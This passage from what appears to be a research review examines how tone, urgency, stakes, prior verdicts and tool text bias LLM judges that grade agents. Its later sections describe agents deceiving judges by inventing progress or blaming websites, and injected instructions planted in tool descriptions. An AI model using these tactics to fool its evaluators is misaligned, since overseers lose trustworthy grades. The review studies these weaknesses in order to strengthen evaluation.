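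Their account compares average scores. Let Δ be the judge's average under neutral instructions minus the human average, so that a positive Δ means the judge is more lenient than the humans. Let D be the change in the judge's average when the tone changes. The change in the distance between judge and humans is then

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If A is negative, the tone has brought the judge's strictness closer to the humans', so agreement between them should rise, whereas agreement should fall if A is positive.

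Suppose the human average is 1.0 and the judge's is 1.5, so Δ = 0.5. Rude instructions lower the judge's average to 1.3, so D = −0.2. Then A = |0.5 − 0.2| − |0.5| = −0.2, and rudeness seems to have improved the judge. If the humans were more generous and averaged 1.6, Δ would be −0.1 and A would be |−0.1 − 0.2| − |−0.1| = +0.2, so rudeness would seem to have made the judge worse. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether rude prompts help or hurt.

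The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 0.543 higher than the humans on average under neutral instructions. It became stricter under both rude and deferential instructions, and its agreement with the humans rose. Zhang and Li measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.430 under neutral instructions and rose by 0.054 at the rude extreme and 0.053 at the deferential one. The other judges showed small or irregular changes. For the flagship models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, kappa at either extreme was within 0.012 of its neutral value.

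Across the seven judges that don't reason at length before answering, A and the change in kappa had a rank correlation of −0.80. But both quantities come from the same scores, so chance variation in those scores could make them correlate. The researchers therefore split the queries in two, calculated A on one half and the change in kappa on the other, then swapped the halves. The correlation was still −0.68 (p = 0.019).

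Rankings changed much less than the judge's agreement with human scores. In the experiment, the largest average change in NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.011. Shifting every score by the same amount can change agreement without changing the order. For example, a judge that gives three passages 3, 2 and 1 where humans gave 2, 1 and 0 gets every score wrong but still ranks the passages correctly.

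Tone changed the ranking of the passages somewhat. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings, fell as low as 0.743 between the neutral ranking and one under a different tone. Some reordering is expected because the scores are whole numbers. When a judge's average falls by 0.2, it has taken a point off some passages and left others unchanged, which creates and breaks ties.

Tone in tool outputs could affect rankings more than tone in the instructions did. All the passages in this experiment came with the same instructions, so any shift in severity applied to all of them, but the tone of tool outputs differs from run to run. If alarmed messages make a judge a little stricter, an agent whose backup tool prints messages in capitals loses points and its competitor doesn't. That can change their order even though the judge can still assess the work. Whether tool outputs cause such shifts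 is untested.

Zhang and Li call their explanation a robust association, not an identified mechanism. They measured politeness with one classifier, used only three wordings per level, and set no threshold for how small a change in rankings would count as safe. The rude instructions also changed more than tone. One includes "Don't waste my time with explanations", which is an instruction about how much to write.

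A deferential instruction to Gemini 3.5 Flash cut kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, the largest change in the study. The two other wordings at that level had the same politeness score but didn't cause a similar drop, so something about that particular wording affected the judge. A tester who had tried only that wording would probably have blamed deference.

### Why judges react differently

Two judges may disagree about a warm reply because only one of them notices the warmth, or because both notice it and only one cares. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, set out to separate these explanations. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall. In separate calls they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including politeness, warmth, enthusiasm, confidence and forcefulness. (Urgency and alarm are not on the list.)

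Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed in 85.9% of comparisons on which response had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. The 85.9% figure excludes two unreliable judges and covers only the roughly one-fifth of possible comparisons in which both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

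To find out what each judge cares about, the researchers fitted a model that predicts its overall choice from its attribute judgments:

Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d records which response has more of one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The weights were stable when the researchers refitted them on different halves of the data, but differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

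These weights describe associations. Empathetic responses may also tend to be better in ways that the model captures badly, so a large weight on empathy doesn't prove that adding a sympathetic sentence would make the judge favour a response. Showing that would take a paired test. Still, different priorities would help explain why a wrapper that misleads one safety judge has no effect on another. They also suggest that testing one judge reveals little about another, even if both can recognise an alarmed message.

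### Large early effects and small recent ones

The numbers so far are mostly small, but earlier work found much larger ones. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, introduced CALM, a framework for measuring twelve biases in LLM judges, including a reaction to emotional tone. Six judges chose the better of two answers, then chose again after a model had rewritten one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They kept their original choice in only 65% to 80% of cases, compared with at least 97% when they saw the same pair twice without any rewriting.

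Even these figures understate the effect, because they average cases where the originally worse answer became emotional with cases where the better one did. When the worse answer became emotional, judges almost always kept their choice, as expected if an emotional tone lowers their rating of an answer. GPT-4o kept its choice 98.7% of the time when the worse answer became angry, but only 24.3% of the time when the better answer did. Cheerfulness had a much smaller effect, and GPT-4o kept its choice in 72.7% of cases when the better answer became cheerful.

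Recent results may plausibly differ because models have improved, but these studies provide little direct evidence for this, since none of them runs the same test on old and new judges. Improvement is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, produced both very small and very large effects depending on what it was asked to do.

The best demonstration that tone changes a judge's verdicts is *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026). It tested GPT-4o-mini on short factual answers in four language varieties, some assertive and some hedged with phrases like "I think". When the model had the correct answer for reference and marked each answer right or wrong, its accuracy was 99.8% for both styles. It was then shown two correct answers side by side, one assertive and one hedged, and asked which was more correct. It chose the assertive answer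 in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, although it could have declared a tie.

The model and the answers were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from asking for a comparison. A small preference can decide a close comparison even when it is too small to turn a pass into a fail. Say a judge would give two answers 8.0 and 7.9, the pass mark is 6, and an angry tone lowers a score by 0.2. If the better answer is angry, both answers still pass, but the judge prefers the other one. By the same reasoning, tone shouldn't often outweigh a large difference in quality. Datta and Baitalik found that the judge preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 cases.

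(Hedging is not a clean example of tone, but both answers named the same fact, and the judge had the reference in front of it.)

CALM's design made the choice close in this way. Both answers in each pair were meant to be factually correct and complete, and the better one was meant to be clearer, more coherent and more satisfying to users. An emotional rewrite may therefore have removed the better answer's advantage, which is the problem Lukassen and colleagues raised. Such a rewrite also replaces the wording of the whole answer, whereas a wrapper leaves the original intact.

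Some of the changes that Ye and colleagues count as bias may be reasonable responses to broad criteria. CALM's prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and tone has some bearing on helpfulness. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two correct answers to a question about dictionary guide words. When the better answer was reworded in an angry tone, the judge still described it as more direct and precise, but switched to the other because users might find the angry one off-putting. That is a defensible reading of "helpful", though the switch would be an error if correctness had been the only criterion.

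Added claims, by contrast, make some of the recent results look larger. The wrappers that produced the 19.9% and 12.3% flip rates contain claims, and so do the persuasion study's most effective sentences. But added claims can't explain CALM's large numbers, because its rewrites were supposed to leave the content unchanged.

The form of the question therefore seems to explain more of the conflict than the age of the models does, although a direct test would need old and new judges to grade the same pairs using both forms of question. If an evaluator asks whether the backup agent correctly reported the two missing files, capitals in the tool's output will probably change few verdicts. The risk is greater if the evaluator asks which of two almost equally good backup runs is better overall and only one contains the capitals. Instructions that define what counts as better can reduce that risk,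 but tone can still decide the verdict when the runs are close on every stated criterion.

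## Urgency, stakes and the mood of earlier messages

An urgent message can convey several things at once. Suppose the backup tool had added that the nightly backup slot closes in ten minutes and that tomorrow's payroll depends on the two missing files. Suppose also that a page of angrily worded warnings from other jobs came first. The ten minutes create time pressure, the payroll raises the stakes, and the warnings set a negative mood. Each could affect a judge differently. Time pressure might make it check less, high stakes might change how sure it needs to be before it fails a run, and a negative mood might bias its view of whatever comes next.

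No published experiment appears to test whether urgent wording changes an LLM judge's verdicts, in tool outputs or anywhere else. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from judges reading other kinds of text and from models doing tasks other than judging.

### Time pressure

People under time pressure judge differently partly because they have less time to think. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares how people and language models decide whether someone has broken a rule. It describes an experiment in which people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's literal text than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. But telling a model to hurry doesn't change how long it takes to process its input, so any effect on a model must come from the words themselves.

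Urgent wording can shorten the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared normal and urgent prompts on three sets of questions, and nearly all models gave shorter answers to the urgent ones. Llama-70B used 10.4% fewer tokens on simple science questions, 6.5% fewer on mathematics problems and 6.7% fewer on graduate-level science, while its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Shorter reasoning may do more harm when a judge grades a long trajectory, since it could skip the step that went wrong.

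Urgent wording can also change a decision. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared negotiating agents that were reminded at every turn that a deadline was approaching with agents that saw a countdown of the time left. The agents with the reminder reached more deals, although the reminder contained less information than the countdown. Urgent wording might similarly lead a judge to settle for a verdict sooner. But the reminder included an instruction to act with urgency and a claim about a deadline, while an urgently worded log line contains neither and isn't addressed to the judge.

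### High stakes

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how stated stakes affect LLM judges. The experiment used 1,520 replies of four kinds: safe and helpful, subtly harmful or misleading, refusals, and overtly harmful. Three judges labelled every reply safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. Each of the other three added one consequence: low scores would lead to the model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

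The judges became somewhat more lenient. Averaged over all kinds of reply on the two safety benchmarks, each judge's rate of "unsafe" labels fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the message. The paper emphasises a larger fall of 9.8 points, on subtly harmful replies to one benchmark's prompts. DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of these replies unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% after the message about deployment.

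A judge could have a reason to take stakes into account. Let p be the probability that a reply is unsafe, a the cost of condemning a safe reply, and m the cost of missing an unsafe one. Calling the reply unsafe has the lower expected cost when pm > (1 − p)a, which is the same as

p > a / (a + m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge should call a reply unsafe once p exceeds 0.5. The threat of removal makes condemning a safe reply worse. If that is now three times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the judge should be more lenient. Deployment to millions of users makes a miss worse instead, and if a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the judge should be stricter. Gupta and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the judges became more lenient after the deployment message too, so weighing how bad each mistake is doesn't explain their behavior.

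How firm is the finding of leniency? The paper divides the safety results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, kind of reply and message. It counts 58 cells as lenient and calculates that chance would produce so many less than once in a thousand times. That count includes cells in which nothing changed. The paper's detailed results give these totals:

| Benchmark | Fewer "unsafe" labels | No change | More "unsafe" labels |
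|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

The cells aren't independent, because all three messages share one neutral baseline. For example, DeepSeek-V3 labelled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt and none under the other prompts, so one verdict on one refusal produced three lenient cells. A split of 46 to 16 would be very unlikely by chance if the cells were independent, but the shared baseline makes it more likely.

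Averaging the three messages leaves 24 comparisons, each with its own baseline. The judge became more lenient in 17, became stricter in 5, and did not change in 2. A sign test on the 17 and 5 gives p ≈ 0.017, which probably still overstates the evidence because the three judges read the same replies. Overall, there is moderate evidence of increased leniency, but nearly all of it comes from HarmBench, since on WildGuard the judge became more lenient in 6 comparisons and stricter in 5.

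The experiment also has no baseline for random variation in the verdicts. Each judge evaluated each reply once per prompt, and DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

The messages about consequences may have had their effect for reasons unrelated to the consequences. The abstract describes the change as one brief sentence, but each message has two sentences under a heading that marks them as important, and they reveal that an evaluation is under way. No condition added a neutral text of the same length, although other changes to a judge's prompt also affect its strictness. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff made judges' instructions longer and more detailed, without mentioning stakes, their measure of leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for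 the same thing in different words. Agreement between verdicts fell on all four tasks, even after allowing for each judge's disagreement with itself. In the stakes experiment, the three messages had nearly the same average effect (3.0, 2.6 and 3.0 points), as one would expect if the judges were reacting more to the added text than to the consequences it described.

On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B seems to have become more lenient overall. It labelled fewer harmful replies unsafe, but it also wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, 7.3% instead of 10.0%. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark not included in the count of 72 cells, DeepSeek-V3 became up to 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers to ordinary questions but up to 11.3 points stricter towards refusals to answer them.

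These results are weak evidence about tool outputs. The messages were in the system prompt, which a judge has more reason to trust than a log, and they concerned what would happen to the model being evaluated. Tool outputs are more likely to contain information about the stakes of the task, such as a payroll that depends on two files. It is unknown whether that information makes a judge lenient, strict or neither.

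### The mood of earlier messages

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of approvals or rejections affects later verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They saw each test item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The study had 84,088 responses, excluding duplicates.

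The abstract reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards the earlier verdicts, with negative histories pulling harder. The study's own formula doesn't support this description. It defines a bias score

BS = P(r* | history) − P(r* | fresh conversation),

where r* is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that the model said "no" less often than in a fresh conversation. Translating the scores into approvals gives:

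| History | Average bias score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |

The five-point figure is the average of the middle column, which combines changes in "no" and "yes" answers. If the formula is right, every kind of history made approval more likely, by about nine points on average, and negative histories pushed judges away from the earlier verdicts. Two other parts of the paper support this reading. In a code review test, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" started at 0.13 and rose after both negative and positive histories. In the printed examples, the same model rejected a rude but harmless comment ten times out of ten in a fresh conversation, but approved it ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history.

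A contrast effect might explain those examples, because the negative histories on comments contained hate speech and threats, and a rude remark looks mild next to them. But contrast can't explain why positive histories also led to more approvals. The direction of the effect is uncertain and its cause is unknown, so it isn't safe to predict that a judge will become harsher after a series of bad runs.

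The evidence that history matters is stronger. In 15.3% of the cells, a model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty, and in a follow-up on two small models, the position of the lopsided verdicts in the conversation made no difference. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift fell to about a quarter of its size on GPT-4.1 Nano and about two-fifths on Llama 3.2 3B, so the length of the conversation accounts for only part of it. The size of the effect is less certain, because 7% of all responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

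Temkit attributes the shift to the tone of the conversation, but the histories differed in much more than tone. A mostly-"no" history contained bad code and correct rejections of it, while a mostly-"yes" history contained good code. Testing mood would require the same items and verdicts, worded calmly in one history and angrily in the other. Nobody seems to have run this test. If the capitals from an earlier backup run are still in context when the judge grades a calendar entry, AMEL is a reason to worry about the earlier run and its grade, but not about the capitals specifically.

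### Earlier scores

Some systems show a judge the previous score when it grades a revised version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects the next score. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also presented the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the answer, but the judge had no way to tell.

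Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

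(The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error.)

Anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates towards itself, explains only part of the effect of showing a judge a previous score. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, seeing a previous score lowered the new one by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. When it scored a summary, it gave about a quarter of a point more for each extra point in the previous score. The judge may often have been reacting to being told that someone had already rejected the answer. If that were true, looking harder for faults would be sensible, so the effect is as much a response to a claim as a bias.

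A test on real data shows that a wrong earlier label can cause errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues took messages from a compliance system, with human labels in three categories, and gave GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label for each. On messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had judged 167 of these messages correctly without an earlier label, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of them (10.2%).

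Telling the judge to disregard the earlier result had mixed success. On the compliance messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. But on the summary, the previous score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

In all these tests, the earlier verdict was about the same piece of work. A grade left over from a different backup run is much weaker evidence about the next run, so a judge has less reason to follow it. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge would follow it anyway.

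### Emotional context and decisions

Researchers have also compared how models answer with and without emotional text in tasks other than judging, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models advise a user who wanted to make a rash decision, such as quitting a stable job to write full time based on 500 followers and $75 a month. The user gave the facts over several messages, either neutrally or with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' endorsement of the user's plan averaged 18.6 in the neutral conversations and 31.5 in the emotional ones.

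Five of the six models endorsed the plan significantly more in the emotional conversations. The largest increase was 22.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 fell 3.1 points, which is well within chance. Price didn't predict which models were affected, since GPT-5.5, another flagship, rose by 13.2 points.

The increase in the endorsement score may partly reflect kindness, because four of the score's eight items are encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone. A model that gave a desperate user the same warnings more gently would score higher. The emotional messages also add information. A user who says they can't hold on much longer has given a reason to change jobs, though not a reason to expect success as a writer.

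In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks. This had very little effect on accuracy when the questions had definite answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% without emotion and between 94.6% and 95.4% with each of six emotions. Stronger wording made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

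Rewording the mathematics problems had a larger effect than adding emotion to them. Across four models, accuracy on paraphrased emotional versions was 1.3 to 7.8 points below the original. This is another reason to include a neutrally reworded copy in the paired test.

In a third experiment, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*) had agents imagine an emotional scene and then choose cards over many rounds from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Emotion had no significant effect on average. Anger made one agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made a similar agent built on GPT-oss-20b settle later. With 18 runs per setting and many combinations of model and agent, some such differences would turn up by chance.

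These results are compatible if emotional text mainly affects questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as how to advise a distressed user, rather than mathematics problems, which have only one. The studies of judges fit this explanation. In Temkit's data, history had about twice as large an effect on items where the model's answers already varied in fresh conversations, and the stakes messages had their largest effects on subtly harmful replies. In the backup run, a judge would probably still report the right number of missing files after reading a page of furious warnings, but its verdict on whether the agent's advice was "good enough" would be more likely to change.

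### Whether a judge's reasons reveal the influence

Gupta and colleagues report that, in their experiment, reading the judges' explanations would not have exposed any of the verdicts swayed by irrelevant information. They searched the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only judge whose reasoning they inspected, for signs that it was thinking about consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments.

The keyword search would have missed a judge that referred to the consequences in other words. Finding zero matches is also suspicious, because the list included common words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and common phrases such as "I need to be careful". Some of these should appear by accident in thousands of passages of reasoning about harmful requests. The search may not have received the full reasoning, and the paper reports no check on passages known to contain a match.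 The paper's detailed results also account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. The claim that the influence was invisible therefore needs a better test, ideally with people reading a sample of the reasoning.

Other evidence makes the general conclusion plausible. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) labelled pairs of answers as written by an expert, an ordinary person or a language model, or as old or new. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer answers with the "expert" and "new" labels, but their explanations rarely mentioned the labels and cited the quality of the content instead. Temkit's printed examples follow the same pattern. After GPT-4.1 Nano switched from rejecting a comment to approving it, its explanation was that the comment expressed an opinion without breaking any guidelines. That is a good reason, but it applied equally when the model rejected the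 comment in a fresh conversation.

Judges sometimes name the influence in their explanations, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the angry answer about guide words and the mathematics judges did with the persuasive sentences. They may be more likely to mention an influence that could pass for a valid reason for their judgment. An angry reply can count against an agent that deals with customers, but capital letters in a backup tool's output are hard to blame on the agent. If judges do follow this pattern, their explanations would be least informative about tone that should be irrelevant, and an evaluator would need the paired test to detect its effect.

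## Text from tools in the grading of agents

A judge sees an urgent log line alongside the agent's own account of the same event, and may not give the two equal weight. The tone of a tool output could matter more than the tone of an answer if judges trust tools more than other sources, or less if they treat tool outputs as mere data. Experiments on models in other roles suggest that models give more weight to factual claims when they come from a tool, but less weight to instructions from tools.

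### Claims and orders

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. All nine models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user.

The researchers describe the effect of such a claim as

log [p(v) / p(t)] = w · log [q(v) / q(t)] + φ,

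where v is the claimed answer and t the correct one. The model's probabilities are q before it sees the claim and p afterwards. The term φ is the push that the claim gives to v, and w is the share of its earlier opinion that the model keeps. An ideal reasoner would keep all of it, so w would be 1. In the nine models, w ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 after a user's claim and from 0.00 to 0.44 after a tool's. Gemma-4-E4B had 0.60 for users and 0.00 for tools. If that model starts out thinking 127 is twenty times as likely as 137, the advantage shrinks to about six to one after a user's claim and vanishes after a tool's, even before φ is added.

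Much of this extra trust seems to come from text being presented as a tool's result, rather than from the channel it arrives through. The tool's name made little difference in Kawada and Kellis's tests. But when a user wrote "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", models adopted the wrong value more often, by a median of 17.6 percentage points. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found something similar in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A wrong answer from a lookup tool swayed the models strongly, and most were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned it.

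The layout of the prompt matters too. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and planted a wrong code in the conversation. The model gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of 24 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. But when the user first announced two records and asked the model to inspect both, the model gave the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials with plain text and 57 of 60 with a tool result. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), which tested one open-weight model, points out that the usual comparisons change a claim's position in the prompt along with its source, and concludes that position matters more.

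In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious instructions either in a tool's description, which tells a model what the tool does, or in its output. In the five models designed for use as agents, the instructions succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% in outputs. Nine of the ten models in the study followed them more often in descriptions. This would help explain why someone might give a judge untrusted text as the result of a mock tool call.

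These experiments all tested models that were answering questions or carrying out tasks, and a judge may see tool text in a different form. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, turns an agent's whole run into ordinary text, with the word "Result" before each tool output. The judge then receives the backup tool's message as part of a long document pasted into its prompt. A judge gets a true tool result only when it calls a tool itself. It has to infer the source of everything else from labels in the text and from how each line sounds.

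### Style as a clue to who is speaking

Chat models read a conversation as one stream of text, in which markers called role tags show whether each part comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs. The hierarchy protects an LLM judge only if the judge keeps track of where each part comes from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of text more from its style than from its role tags.

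Their evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers took ordinary web text, put identical passages inside each of five kinds of role tag, and trained a probe to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the probe could learn only what the tags themselves change inside the model. For each token t (a word or part of one), it gives a score such as

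Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

where hₜ is the model's internal state at that token. There is a matching score for each of the other roles, including the model's private reasoning.

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where its Userness was only 2%. The researchers repeated the test on 200 real conversations and four models. Messages in a user's style had a Userness of 76% to 88% even inside tool tags, and never scored above 20% as tool text.

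These scores also predict behaviour. In one test, the researchers planted the same command in web pages, surrounded it with different text and had an agent summarise the pages. The agent obeyed in 2% of cases when the command's Userness was lowest and in 70% when it was highest. Another test used attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. Rephrasing them to keep the argument but remove the style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

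Syed and Yasaei's result is hard to explain by style alone, since the same words succeeded about eight times as often in a description as in an output. Location must also affect behaviour. Models may also recognise familiar attacks in tool outputs, which is how Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain why plain injections mostly fail. Their probes covered only four open models of up to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better.

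Role confusion makes its clearest prediction about urgent tool text that contains a command. A log line with an instruction to treat a failure as serious sounds like it came from a user, and a judge might apply it as if it were part of the grading criteria. "2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!!" contains no instruction, so mistaking it for a user's text would have less effect. The judge could even give the fact less weight because of the capitals, if they make the line sound like a worried person instead of a program and if models trust people's claims less than tool outputs. This last inference combines two separate studies, and nobody has tested it.

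The role-confusion study also suggests that tone could spread from a tool output to the model reading it, but lists this as an open question and does not test it. An enthusiastic product page might make an agent more enthusiastic and nudge it towards recommending a purchase. The equivalent for a judge would be a cheerful tool output that leads to a more generous verdict.

### When the agent contradicts the evidence

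*Gaming the Judge*, from January 2026, found that judges often side with the agent when its account conflicts with a tool's output, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models readily believe tools. The study used 800 runs by web agents on 659 tasks such as booking and shopping. A model rewrote the agent's written reasoning at every step but left its actions and observations, usually screenshots, unchanged. Nine judges that can read images then graded both versions.

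Two kinds of rewrite were meant to change only the style, making the agent sound either more competent or more reflective. The other three added false or misleading content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that never occurred, or redefining the task without saying so. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge passes.

Making the agent sound competent raised that rate by 5 to 10 points, though this probably overstates the effect of style, because at least one of those rewrites also added a claim. The reflective style had a smaller effect. Inventing progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 points on two of the weaker judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Blaming the website raised it on stronger judges too, by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini, which more than doubled o4-mini's rate.

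The abstract's figure of "up to 90%" seems to be a relative increase. In one comparison, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to 56%. The judge reversed 41.8% of its correct failing verdicts.

One reason judges favor the agent's account over the screenshots may be that the agent attributes its invented progress to a tool, which makes the claim more credible. An agent that writes that the system has confirmed a date resembles the user who says that a calculator showed a number. The judge also has to interpret a screenshot, whereas the agent states its conclusion outright. Replacing the screenshots with written captions reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false positives only to 17.5 points, so difficulty with images is at most part of the explanation.

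A smaller case study compared two live agents on 50 web tasks. Both used GPT-5-mini, but one had instructions to describe problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and present problems as minor. They succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, by 19.6 percentage points with GLM-4.1V and 22.9 with GPT-4o. Comparing live agents is closer to how a real agent might mislead a judge than rewriting old runs, but it is weaker evidence about tone, because playing down a problem changes what the agent reports, and the two agents may also have acted differently.

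Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped, but not enough. The table gives the rise in false positives, in percentage points, when the agent's reasoning contained invented progress:

| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, reduced wrongly reversed verdicts by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but the share of successful runs that judges recognised also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress, so much of the apparent improvement is a severity shift.

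Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off outside judging. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. But when a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 changed its answer far less often than Sonnet 5, even when the change would have been right (27% against 98%). A judge trained to resist text in its context might likewise stop using the facts in that text.

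Taking a majority of several verdicts worked better against style than against false claims. With GPT-4o, going from 4 votes to 32 cut the increase in false positives from about 23% to 15% when the agent merely sounded competent, and from about 93% to 84% when it invented progress. These also look like relative increases. Repeated votes can cancel chance variation and perhaps a weak influence, but they can't do much about a false statement that the judge believes nearly every time.

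The study varies the agent's words but not the tool's, which is the reverse of the paired test. It is hard to guess from these results what the paired test would find. A judge that overlooks what the screen displays may also overlook its tone. An alarmed tone in tool outputs would then do little harm, but the judge would still grade poorly. The study also focuses on failed runs that judges wrongly pass, so it provides little evidence on whether an alarmed tone makes judges fail good runs.

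### Whether judges use the tool results at all

Tone can affect a judge only through text that the judge takes into account. Mohammadi's customer-support experiment gives a way to measure how much of a run a judge uses. It pairs each faulty run with the clean run from which it came and calculates

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

A judge that flags runs indiscriminately can find most of the faults and still have a Δ of zero. The 8B model in the experiment flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones, for a Δ of −0.012. A 14B model had a Δ of +0.83 when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

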